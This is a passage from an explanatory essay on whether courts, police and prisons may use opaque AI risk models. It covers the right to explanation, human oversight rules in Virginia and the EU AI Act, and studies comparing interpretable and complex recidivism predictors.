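Zerilli and colleagues are less impressed by the practice of giving reasons. They cite a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which experimenters asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. Adding "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, made people more likely to agree. The full results give more support to those who defend giving reasons. When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60 per cent of people agreed without a reason, 93 per cent with the empty reason and 94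 per cent with a real one. With twenty pages, 24 per cent agreed whether they heard no reason or the empty one, and 42 per cent agreed when given a real one. People seem to examine reasons more carefully when they have something to lose by agreeing, as they do in court.

A direct defence of the double standard is that engineers choose how a program works and can often change it, while nobody can choose how a judge's brain works, so it is fair to ask more of engineers. Babic and Cohen similarly argue that the law cannot require judges to report motives they may not know themselves, whereas a short scoring system can show exactly which facts produced its result.

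The crash of Lion Air flight 610 in 2018, which killed 189 people, shows why design can matter. A faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and an automatic system pushed it down. Someone explaining this in terms of beliefs and aims would say that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "wanted" to lower it. That explanation predicts the system's behaviour fairly well, but it leaves out the engineers' mistake of letting the system depend on a single sensor. Investigators need to know the design to find such a mistake, although for a very large network even that may not be enough.

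People and machines can be treated equally without asking for less explanation. An article on the legal forum Verfassungsblog argues that public agencies should keep the existing human standard for decisions that use AI. The agency would have to explain each decision in ordinary language and remain responsible for it, however the decision was reached. Like Zerilli and colleagues, the article argues that publishing the mathematics would not meet this need.

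### Planning ahead and correcting mistakes

Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that explanations are valuable because of what they let people do. In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without telling him the charge. Even if he were guilty and the court were never wrong, he could not have planned his life to avoid punishment or prepared a defence.

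He lacks what Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy", the ability to have a say in the rules, follow them in pursuit of one's own goals, and hold officials to account for mistakes. The last two depend on each other, since planning around rules is of little use if nobody will correct a mistake in applying them. People have the strongest claim to these abilities in institutions that they cannot avoid and where officials have power over them, such as criminal courts.

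Vredenburgh's argument does not depend on anything specific to computers, so it implies that an opaque bureaucracy owes people explanations too. This makes it a good answer to the charge of a double standard. She asks for explanations of the rules and of how the system affects the population, with free experts to help people use them, but she does not require a trace of every calculation.

An explanation helps defendants plan only if the tool uses facts they can change, such as whether they attend court, rather than facts like their age. Explanations are more important in criminal cases for correcting mistakes, which average accuracy doesn't help defendants do. A defendant who learns that a tool is right for about 90 per cent of people still doesn't know whether their own score is wrong, or which entry in their file to check.

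In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that people have no right to most kinds of explanation for most decisions, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. Even if they are correct in general, a court that imprisons people has duties that most bureaucracies do not, and the legal basis for those duties doesn't depend on settling the philosophical question.

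### Being right on average

Suppose a recording shows 25 prisoners in a yard, 24 of whom attack a guard while one stands aside, but it is too blurred to tell who is who. A rule that convicted all 25 would be right 96 per cent of the time, a higher rate than most tests of guilt could achieve. Most people would still think it wrong to convict any of them on this evidence, because the evidence against the innocent prisoner is the same as the evidence against the others. Accuracy alone therefore does not justify punishment, at least for anyone who thinks that punishment must rest on what the individual did.

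A utilitarian, who judges an act by its effects on everyone concerned, may be less troubled. *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests* (Bracanovic, 2026) examines the demand for individual sentencing in light of Peter Singer's utilitarianism and argues that faith in the superiority of human judgment may be unfounded. This argument will not persuade people who think the 25 convictions would be wrong whatever good they did.

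A risk forecast differs from a finding of guilt because it concerns something that nobody has yet done. A judge who thinks a defendant will reoffend is also drawing on experience of other people. Chiao adds that, under bail law, the decision depends on whether someone's risk is too high, and two people can pose the same risk for different reasons. He also warns against insisting that no two cases are alike, because that would make it impossible to show that a court had treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants in the same position.

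Chiao accepts that one version of the objection still holds. Two people can have the same score but differ in a way that a judge would notice and the tool does not measure. For example, a burglar with a long record may have lost the use of both legs since the last conviction. The tool would still count every conviction, and because such cases are rare, the error would barely affect its accuracy in a test on thousands of people. Only research can establish how often judges notice such facts and how often they act on irrelevant ones.

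### What the tests would have to include

A single accuracy figure from the seller is not enough to replace an explanation. Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* points out that people decide which data to use, how to handle missing records, what the tool should predict and where to set the cut-offs. A seller that makes all these choices and also runs the test can make a weak tool look good. Independent testers need to run the tool on cases that were not used to build it. The R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* goes further, proposing that governments buy open-source sentencing tools whose code, weights and anonymised training data anyone can audit.

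Testers also need to report errors separately for each group. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people from each of two groups:

| Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 400 | 200 |
| Of these, labelled "high risk" | 280 | 60 |
| People with no new arrest | 600 | 800 |
| Of these, labelled "high risk" | 180 | 160 |
| Correct labels in total | 700 | 700 |

The tool is correct for 70 per cent of people in each group, but its mistakes differ between the groups. Among people with no new arrest, it wrongly labels 30 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B "high risk". Among people with a new arrest, it misses 30 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B. Overall accuracy also makes the tool look better than it is, because a rule that labelled nobody in group B "high risk" would have been correct for about 80 per cent of them.

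Results from one place may not hold in another, so each court needs a local check, which can be slow. To estimate a wrong-label rate of about 20 per cent to within three percentage points, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, testers need about 680 people who had no new arrest. A county that releases 150 such people from a minority group each year would need about four and a half years to collect enough cases for that group.

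Conditions can change after a tool is tested. Suppose one in five people labelled "high risk" misses a court date, and the court then starts sending text reminders that halve that rate. The label now implies twice the actual risk, although the tool has not changed. Using the tool can also change the data available for testing it, because judges who follow it will jail people with high scores, who then drop out of the data. Testers therefore have to repeat their checks after any major change in policing, court practice or the population.

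A tool's effects need testing as well as its forecasts. As *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* points out, algorithms in criminal justice influence decisions but do not make them, so an accurate score may still lead to worse decisions about who goes to jail. Huq (2019) would judge a tool by its long-term effects on racial inequality, which may take years to appear and are hard to separate from the effects of other changes during that time.

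Explanations can help testers decide which conditions to try. The network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background could pass many tests on photographs with the same mix of backgrounds. It would fail on a husky in the snow, but testers who knew only its accuracy would have no particular reason to try such a photograph.

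## The view that opaque systems may advise but a person must decide

Under the fifth view, courts, police and prisons may consult an opaque model as long as a person makes the decision and answers for it. This is called advisory use. It relies on people's ability to spot a model's mistakes, as someone who knows dogs could have done with the husky in the snow. Virginia, the European Union and a US task force have all written versions of this view into law or guidance.

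### What a person adds

A judge must give reasons and can lose office for bad behaviour, and so can answer for a sentence in a way that a program cannot. This is a reason to have a person decide only if that person has a real choice. A prison officer who has twenty seconds to approve each score and never sees the file does not control the result, even though prisoners can blame the officer for it.

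A person can also consider facts that the designers did not plan for. If the 22-year-old tells the court about a job that starts on Monday and a grandmother who needs daily care, the toy network's score stays at 0.73. The judge can ask questions, decide whether to believe the answers and work out what they imply. A developer could add inputs for jobs and relatives, but any list would leave out some facts.

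Mercy is even harder to delegate, because it means imposing less than the rules would justify. A judge might shorten a dying burglar's sentence without thinking the burglary any less serious. A programmer could write in a discount for terminal illness, but every dying prisoner could then invoke it, which would make it a rule rather than an act of mercy. Officials, however, may be more merciful to people who resemble them. Legislators could allow departures from a score only in the defendant's favour, but officials could still treat some defendants more leniently than others.

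Opacity most weakens the fourth argument, that a person can correct the system's mistakes. Suppose a tool labels 1,000 people and gets 700 right, and a judge then reverses 100 of the labels. Accuracy improves only if more than half of those 100 were wrong. A judge who picked them at random would reverse about 30 wrong labels and 70 right ones, and accuracy would fall from 70 to 66 per cent. If 60 of the 100 were wrong, accuracy would rise to 72 per cent.

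Judges can beat random selection when they have information that the tool lacks, for example, that an arrest on the record belongs to somebody else. They are much less likely to spot a fault in the weights. A judge who sees one score at a time would have no reason to suspect that the toy network sometimes gives people with more arrests a lower score. When an opaque score looks odd, the judge cannot tell whether the model is wrong or has picked up a real pattern.

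### Signing off, deciding first and supervising in bulk

RAND's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026) observes that AI tools differ widely in their influence on human judgment, although people often discuss and govern them as a single category. A tool's influence can also depend on when an official sees its output.

An official who must decide each case reads the score and the file first, as the judge in *Loomis* did. Afterwards nobody, including the official, can be sure what the decision would have been without the score.

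A judge can avoid that problem by writing a provisional decision with reasons before opening the score, then recording any change. If the judge releases the 22-year-old in the draft but not in the final order, the defence can point to the score as the likely cause. This takes longer, and a judge who has written down a view may be reluctant to change it, in which case the score is wasted.

An official who supervises in bulk sets the cut-offs, watches the totals, checks a sample and can switch the system off, but does not decide individual cases. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a month and 20 are wrong, a random check of 50 has more than a one in three chance of missing all 20. Nobody hears the individual or considers mercy either, so most of the argument for advisory use no longer applies.

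Workload pushes agencies towards this kind of supervision. Cartwright (2026) reports in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that Michigan planned to begin testing a new system for classifying prisoners on 1 December 2026. The nonprofit Recidiviz is helping to develop it. A prisoner's security level affects freedom of movement, supervision, and access to vocational training and higher education. Officials say the new system can analyse data continuously instead of at set intervals, and that it could improve predictions of violence by about 30 per cent. They did not explain in their announcement how they calculated that figure.

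The trial covers only selected men's prisons, but the state has about 32,000 prisoners. If each received a new score and a 15-minute review every month, the reviews would take 8,000 hours a month, the full working time of about 50 people. At one minute each, three or four people could do the work, but they would have little time to read anything except the score. Recidiviz's *Beyond the Buzz* says that with a different tool in Arizona, "the case manager always makes the final call", but that could be true whether each review takes 15 minutes or one.

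### Virginia's change of wording

The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires the judge or other responsible official to make every decision about pretrial release, prosecution, adjudication, sentencing, probation, parole, correctional supervision and rehabilitation. It also prohibits making any such decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker".

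The bill that the Virginia General Assembly first passed, *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2025), instead barred decisions made "solely on the basis of a recommendation or prediction" from such a tool. If a parole official approved every recommendation without opening a file, a prisoner could argue under that wording that the decision rested solely on the prediction, whereas under the wording in force the state can reply that an official was involved.

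The statute says that the official must *make* the decision, so the prisoner could still argue that approving an unread file does not count, and a court might agree. Neither version of the wording stops a score from determining the result. An official could satisfy the earlier one by following the score every time and mentioning one other fact, such as the seriousness of the offence.

In a second change, the statute dropped the word "tool" from the bill's clause preserving legal challenges to the use of a "tool, recommendation, or prediction". This may not matter much, since both versions preserve only the challenges that other law already permits.

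The statute covers any machine-based system or algorithm that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions. A seven-line points score running on a court computer therefore falls under the same rule as a neural network. The statute's list of decisions does not include stops, searches or arrests, so it does not apply when a police officer arrests someone because of a face match.

### The European rules

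The EU's Law Enforcement Directive is a 2016 data protection law for police and other criminal justice authorities. Article 11 prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. Those safeguards must include at least the right to obtain human intervention. A country can therefore let a machine decide and involve a person only when someone requests it.

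The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further by banning predictions that a person will commit a crime when they are "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits (Article 5(1)(d), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 5.1(d)*). The European Commission's *Recital 42* bases the ban on the principle that people should be "judged on their actual behaviour". Characteristics such as nationality, debt, number of children and type of car cannot support such a prediction alone. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

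The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". This is stricter than Virginia's test because the official must have grounds that do not come from the system, not just sign off. But as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, the ban covers only predictions based exclusively on profiling or personality. The Act lists as high-risk the tools that police use to assess the risk of reoffending "not solely on the basis of the profiling" of a person (European Union, 2024). Those tools are legal but carry extra duties.

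These duties still apply when a system only advises. The European Commission gives the example of a system that estimates the danger to a possible victim of domestic violence. Police still decide what protection to offer, but the system counts as high-risk because it influences that decision. The Act exempts some listed systems, but not this one, because it also profiles people.

Article 14 contains the main duty concerning the human decision-maker. According to INNOQ's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". The passage reproduced by activeMind.legal requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The passage specifically mentions systems that provide "recommendations for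 decisions to be taken by natural persons", which describes advisory use.

Most of this duty falls on the provider, the company that supplies the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that focusing on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias. For example, a provider can display a warning, but the agency decides how many cases an officer must finish in an hour. A speaker quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is watching it.

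Article 14 sets a stricter rule for biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each reviewer would miss one false match in five. If they judge independently, both will miss only one in 25, but if the second copies the first, they will still miss one in five. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for certain police uses.

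These oversight duties do not yet apply to risk scoring or face matching. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start date for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the missing standards, on quality management.

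The transition is longer for systems already in use. The duties apply to them only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A prison service that installed a risk tool in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design would have more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay only gives the EU more time and leaves in place requirements for high-risk systems that she considers excessive.

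### An American checklist

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) gives much more detail on what the human decision-maker needs. The Council is a US think tank, and a former chief justice of Texas, Nathan Hecht, chairs the task force that wrote the framework. The framework defines meaningful human oversight as review with "information access, sufficient time, training, override authority, documentation, and accountability". The 20-second approval would fail at least the first two requirements. But the framework is only guidance, and agencies can adapt it as they like.

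An agency begins with six questions about uses that should be off limits:

- Does the system make decisions about liberty "without the possibility of substantial human review"?
- Does it impair a person's right to contest or appeal a decision?
- Does it get around legal protections such as due process?
- Does it track people engaged in lawful, protected activities, or discourage those activities?
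- Does it select people by race, sex or another protected characteristic, with unjustified discriminatory effects?
- Does it systematically undermine human dignity?

If the answer to any question is yes and the agency cannot fix the problem, it should not use the system. The first question covers only whether review is possible, so a system could pass even if officials rarely reviewed its decisions. The requirements for sufficient time and training come later in the framework.

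The agency then assesses how complex the system is. The Council on Criminal Justice asks whether staff can trace and explain each step, whether the same input always gives the same output, and whether the inputs are structured facts instead of images or free text. It also asks whether the agency can fully test the system before using it and whether its logic is fixed. A neural network that scores defendants on eight facts might fail only on tracing. A face-matching network would also fail on inputs, and a chatbot that summarises case files could fail on all five questions.

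For a complex system, the framework recommends independent testing and says the vendor's software should generate a plain-language rationale for each case. This rationale helps a judge only if it accurately describes how the model reached its output.

Any tool that influences decisions on arrest, bail, sentencing or parole counts as a substantial risk, even if a person makes the final decision. The agency should then let people challenge decisions, run a pilot for at least six months and reassess the system every year. Officials should also record a reason whenever they override the tool. That could discourage overrides, because agreeing with the tool takes less writing. Asking for a reason whether officials agree or override would remove that incentive.

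In September 2026 the task force applied its framework to three hypothetical cases: software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio, general-purpose AI in public defenders' offices, and tools for classifying state prisoners. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026), which introduces the cases, warns that the same technology can raise different questions depending on who uses it, for what purpose and with how much capacity for oversight. With police reports, the important check comes before an officer signs the draft, because after that prosecutors and judges will read the program's wording as the officer's own account.

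### The judge's dilemma

Even an official with plenty of time and full authority to override an opaque tool faces a difficulty. Suppose a judge may detain a defendant only if the chance of a new arrest is above 50 per cent. After reading the file and hearing both sides, the judge puts it at 40 per cent. The tool then puts it at 73 per cent. The judge raises the estimate to 55 per cent and orders detention.

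The judge can explain the 40 per cent, but those reasons support release. The other 15 points come from a number that nobody in the courtroom can explain, and they led the judge to jail the defendant. If the judge had stayed at 40 per cent, the defendant would have been released and the judge could have fully explained why, but the tool would have had no effect on the decision.

Calling the score "one factor among many", as courts do, does not solve this problem. The score can affect who goes to jail only by changing some decisions, and in those cases the outcome depends on something the judge cannot explain. Having a person decide ensures that somebody is answerable for the decision, but it does not supply the missing reason. Supporters of advisory use have three possible replies.

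#### Independent reasons

A score can lead a judge to a reason for a decision without being a reason itself. Police use an anonymous tip this way when they follow it to a stolen car and then rely on the car as evidence in court. A judge surprised by a score of 73 per cent might reread the file and find two missed court dates. The judge would then cite the missed dates in the order, and the defence could dispute them. On this account, the tool was useful and the judge can still explain the whole decision.

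A judge who looks for bad signs in a file will usually find one. Suppose each file contains ten details, each with a one in ten chance of looking worrying on a second reading. If the chances are independent, about 65 per cent of files will contain at least one detail that looks worrying. A judge who rereads only high-scoring files will therefore find grounds for detention in many of them, even though low-scoring files might have yielded just as many. Rereading a random selection of low-scoring files as well would show whether those grounds distinguish the two groups.

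The reason must also be independent of the system. Phone records that place a suspect at the scene or elsewhere do not depend on a face match, but the eyewitness identification of Francisco Arteaga followed a face match and depended on it.

#### A narrow role

Agencies could instead limit opaque tools to decisions that cannot make anyone worse off. For example, a court could use a score to release people it would otherwise have detained, but never to detain people it would otherwise have released, so that nobody would go to jail because of a score that no one could explain.

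This works only if people with high scores are treated as they would have been without the tool. If a treatment programme has 50 places and the tool chooses who gets them, everyone it passes over loses a possible place. Judges might also come to treat the lack of a low score as a warning. Under the Council's framework, prison classification would count as a substantial risk because it affects access to education and programmes, even though it may look like a modest administrative use.

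A former Chief Justice of India, D. Y. Chandrachud, would narrow the role further. Jha reports in *Bail can't be based on probability scores* that Chandrachud proposed five tests for AI in courts in a speech on 28 November 2026. Human judges would keep control of judicial decisions, and courts would not use AI probability scores in matters of personal liberty. Courts would also tell litigants when they use AI in a case, make sure the technology reaches people without digital access, and keep sensitive data secure. Courts would not use a tool that failed any of these tests. The speech does not bind Indian courts. If they adopted the ban on probability scores, AI could help with research and administration, but a judge deciding bail could not consult a risk score even as advice.

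#### Known error rates

The third reply is that a judge can justify trusting a source without knowing how it works. If independent testers found that 60 of every 100 local people with a certain score were rearrested, that figure is a reason to trust the score. The defence can contest it by showing, for instance, that the data are old or come from another county. This reply draws on the view that tested accuracy matters more than explanation, and it faces the same objection, that an average does not show whether the tool is wrong about a particular defendant.

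It also creates a problem of double counting. Suppose 30 per cent of defendants are rearrested, or odds of 3 to 7. The judge notices two prior arrests and thinks they double the odds to 6 to 7, or about 46 per cent. The tool's score also implies doubled odds, so the judge doubles them again, to 12 to 7, or about 63 per cent. But if the tool's score was high because of the same two arrests, the judge has counted them twice. The correct estimate was 46 per cent, so the defendant should have gone free under the 50 per cent rule.

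To avoid counting the same facts twice, a judge needs to know at least which facts the tool used and roughly how much they affected the score. For an opaque model, that requires a post hoc explanation, which may not be faithful to the model. A judge who decided entirely by the score would not double count, but would no longer be using it as advice. An interpretable model would let the judge see which facts were already in the score, so the case for taking advice from an opaque one depends on whether it predicts appreciably better.

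## Do opaque models predict better?

Courts gain from tolerating opaque models only if those models predict better than ones people can read. If they do, insisting on a readable model causes harm, because some people will sit in jail who would have caused no trouble, or some will go free and commit crimes that a better forecast could have prevented. Researchers have tried to measure this harm mostly for risk scores, and most have found it small.

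### What accuracy and AUC measure

Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that turn out right. It depends on where someone sets the cut-off between "high risk" and "low risk". AUC, the area under the curve, needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. (The curve plots correct alarms against false alarms as the cut-off moves.)

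Suppose a tool gave scores of 0.73 and 0.27 to two people who later reoffended, and 0.50 and 0.18 to two who didn't. Of the four pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender, the tool ranks three correctly. It gets the fourth wrong because 0.27 is below 0.50. Its AUC, the share of pairs ranked correctly, is therefore 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, studies of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, so the tools ranked 27 to 36 of every 100 such pairs wrongly.

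AUC measures only how well the scores rank people. If the tool halved every score, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a person with a true risk of 73 per cent would appear to have a risk of about 37 per cent. Calibration tests check for this kind of error, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few studies of risk tools report them.

Both measures also depend on whether researchers count arrests, charges, convictions or returns to prison as reoffending. Researchers who count arrests will classify an uncaught burglar as not reoffending and an innocent person who is arrested as reoffending. Even a return to prison does not always indicate recidivism, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. A complex model might therefore score higher than a simpler one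 without predicting offending any better, because it has learned more about where police patrol.

### Short rules against complex models

In the best-known result, which Zerilli cites, a formula using two facts about a defendant predicted reoffending almost as accurately as COMPAS, which uses 137 (Dressel and Farid, 2018, *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*). The result shows that COMPAS's long questionnaire and secret formula added little. COMPAS is itself close to a weighted sum, so the comparison doesn't test neural networks or other complex models, although people often treat it as evidence favoring simple models over complex ones.

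Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, compared rule lists with COMPAS and several complex methods, including random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They divided the records of 6,907 people from Broward County into ten parts, fitted each model on nine parts and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. Rule lists like the three-rule one described earlier were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0 per cent. None of the methods differed significantly in accuracy from the rest. Predicting "no" for everyone would have been right about 54 per cent of the time. A list with only two rules did about as well as COMPAS. It predicted a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three.

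However, a sample of 6,907 cases can't reveal small differences, because chance alone can move an accuracy of 66 per cent by about one percentage point in either direction.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, used much more data: about 250,000 records from Kentucky, along with 1,954 from Broward County. They predicted six kinds of reoffending (any crime, violent, drug, property, felony and misdemeanour) over six months and over two years, which made twelve tasks in each place. For each task they compared the best opaque model with the best interpretable one:

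| Place and period | Gap in AUC, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Broward County, two years | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| Broward County, six months | 0.2 to 2.6 |
| Kentucky, two years | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Kentucky, six months | 0.4 to 1.5 |

A gap of 0.9 means that one model ranks nine more pairs correctly out of every 1,000.

In this study, making a model readable reduced its accuracy very little, but making it short enough to fit on a card reduced it more. One of the best interpretable models adds up a separate curve for each fact and a few more for pairs of facts, and a judge could inspect these curves on a screen. Another uses 28 yes-or-no thresholds based on 14 facts. RiskSLIM, a program that produces short point scores, did somewhat worse than the other interpretable methods in Kentucky.

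Rudin is an author of both studies, and neither included a neural network. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the wider evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods as mixed. They found only one advanced machine-learning model used in practice to assess the risk of crime, a random forest at Pennsylvania's parole board.

### Moving a model to another place

Wang and colleagues found a much larger loss when they fitted a model in one place and tested it in the other. In predicting any reoffending within two years, opaque models fitted in Kentucky lost 3.5 to 6.0 points of AUC when tested in Broward County. When models were fitted in Broward County and tested in Kentucky, opaque ones lost 5.1 to 8.6 points and interpretable ones lost 4.6 to 12.0. A court that borrows a tool from another state may lose several times as much AUC as it could gain by choosing an opaque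 model over an interpretable one.

The point scores that RiskSLIM produced for the two places show why. In Kentucky a person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five. In Broward County the points are for being 31 or younger, having at least four prior misdemeanour charges, and having any charge in the last three years. Both scores convert points into a probability in the same way:

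risk = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − points))

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, one of which led to a charge last year, gets one point on the Kentucky score (an estimated risk of 27 per cent) and two on the Broward County score (50 per cent).

Part of this difference comes from how Wang and colleagues defined reoffending. For Kentucky they counted only charges that led to a conviction, but for Broward County, where they lacked data on later convictions, they counted any charge. By these definitions, 20.4 per cent of people in Kentucky and 45.5 per cent in Broward County reoffended within two years. Reoffending also peaked at different ages, in the early to mid-thirties in Kentucky and between 18 and 29 in Broward County.

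### Models against people

Dressel and Farid also reported that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no criminal justice expertise. They asked 400 people online to read short descriptions of real defendants and predict who would be arrested again. The participants were right 62 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task too easy. The descriptions listed only five facts, all of them relevant, and after each answer the volunteers learned whether they were right. Judges seldom find out. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people, gave feedback only to some of them, and added three datasets. They also fitted a logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, to the facts that the volunteers saw. On the Broward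 County records, the percentages of correct predictions were:

| Prediction | "No" for everyone | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 52 | 62 | 64 | 65 | 68 |
| Arrest for violence | 89 | 60 | 83 | 89 | 89 |

The top row roughly reproduces the original result. In the bottom row, where only 11 per cent of people had a new arrest for violence, the volunteers expected far too many arrests, even though the researchers had told them how rare such arrests were. COMPAS did no better here than a rule that never predicts violence.

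Lin and colleagues then gave some volunteers ten more facts about each person, including details of work and drug use. The extra facts barely helped the volunteers but improved the regression's ranking. In one dataset, 58 per cent of the people who reoffended were in the half that volunteers thought riskiest, little better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The regression's riskiest half included 80 per cent of them.

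The volunteers were not judges, and these descriptions left out distractions that real case files contain. Still, the model that outperformed them was a regression that people can read. The neural network that Refaeli and colleagues tested on COMPAS records was right about 68 per cent of the time, which is close to the regression's accuracy, although the two tests did not use identical data.

### New York bail and the missing outcomes

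The strongest evidence for a complex model comes from the New York City bail records that Chiao relies on. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They used gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The resulting model is too complex for anyone to follow. It predicted who would miss a court date, the only risk that New York law let judges consider.

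Judges had released 73.6 per cent of these defendants. As in Northpointe's pretrial data, the outcomes for the rest are missing, so nobody can directly score a program that would have released some of them. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Estimating the missing outcomes from similar defendants who were released is risky, because the judge may have seen something that the records omit. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, if judges jail every young defendant who has a gang tattoo, the ones they release will make young defendants as a group look safer than they are.

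Kleinberg and colleagues began with comparisons that avoid the problem. Among the one per cent of defendants with the highest predicted risk, judges released almost half, and 56 per cent of those released then missed court.

The researchers next compared strict and lenient judges in New York, who see similar defendants because cases are assigned largely by chance. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants. The next fifth jailed an extra 6.6 per cent of all defendants and had 9.9 per cent fewer missed court dates. The researchers then used the model to choose whom else to jail from among the people the most lenient judges had released, whose behaviour after release was on record. Jailing the same extra number this way would have cut missed court dates by 20.1 per cent. Jailing only 2.8 per cent more defendants would have matched the stricter judges' 9.9 per cent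 reduction.

Finally, the researchers simulated the model making every decision, including releasing people whom judges had jailed. This time they had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. On that assumption, the model could have cut missed court dates by 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed 42 per cent fewer people without more missed dates. They then tested the worst case, in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court, and the gains shrank to about 14 per cent fewer missed dates or 19 per cent fewer people in jail.

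Most of the model's gain over judges did not require an opaque model. Kleinberg and colleagues report that the boosted trees achieved a 25 per cent larger gain than a logistic regression would have. Judges' decisions led to 113 recorded missed appearances per 1,000 defendants. In the simulation, the regression would have reduced that to about 91 and the trees to about 85, a difference of about six.

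That loss of accuracy isn't trivial in a city with hundreds of thousands of cases, and it was largest among the riskiest people. The two models' lists of the riskiest one per cent overlapped on only 30.6 per cent of cases. Of the released defendants who were only on the trees' list, 54 per cent missed court, compared with 40 per cent of those who were only on the regression's list. However, an ordinary regression represents interpretable models poorly. The additive curves that did well in Kentucky can fit curved relationships that a regression misses, and they might have closed some of the gap.

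The simulation also assumes that judges would always follow the model. A program trained to imitate the judges' decisions also outperformed them, which suggests that much of their error came from inconsistency. A later study of New York bail decisions by Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

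### The newest models

Much of the recent research on complex models is too weak to show whether they predict better. In *Machine learning for violence prediction*, Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025) reviewed 38 studies of opaque models. The reported AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, but 31 of the studies had a high risk of bias and only three tested a model on data from elsewhere. Half of the 40 models had fewer than ten violent cases for each variable, although complex methods need more than twenty. A model built from so few cases can fit the quirks of its data and then predict poorly for new people. Kozhevnikova and colleagues recommend opaque models only for highly complex data.

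*From Arraignment to Resolution* (Rosen and Culotta, November 2026) applies a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, to whole court cases. The model uses everything recorded in a case so far, including the clerk's notes, the charges, the bond and the defendant's earlier cases, to predict the outcome of the next hearing. It chooses among twenty outcomes, such as a guilty plea, a continuance or a jail sentence. The data cover 2,533 cases and 19,459 hearings in one mid-sized US city.

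The transformer predicted about 57 per cent of the outcomes correctly when given the number of outcomes at each hearing. Random guessing, weighted by how common each outcome is, got 18 per cent right. A GRU, an older kind of neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time, got 59 per cent, but the difference could be due to chance. For the final outcome of a case, the transformer got 57 per cent right and a smaller network got 49 per cent, but the transformer used the whole case while the smaller network used only the first hearing.

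None of these baselines is an interpretable model fitted to the same information, so the study can't show whether the transformer predicts better than a simple model. A table of what usually follows each kind of hearing and charge would be an obvious one to test. The transformer also predicts what courts do, not whether a defendant will reoffend. Rosen and Culotta intend it for auditing courts and say nobody should use it to decide a defendant's case.

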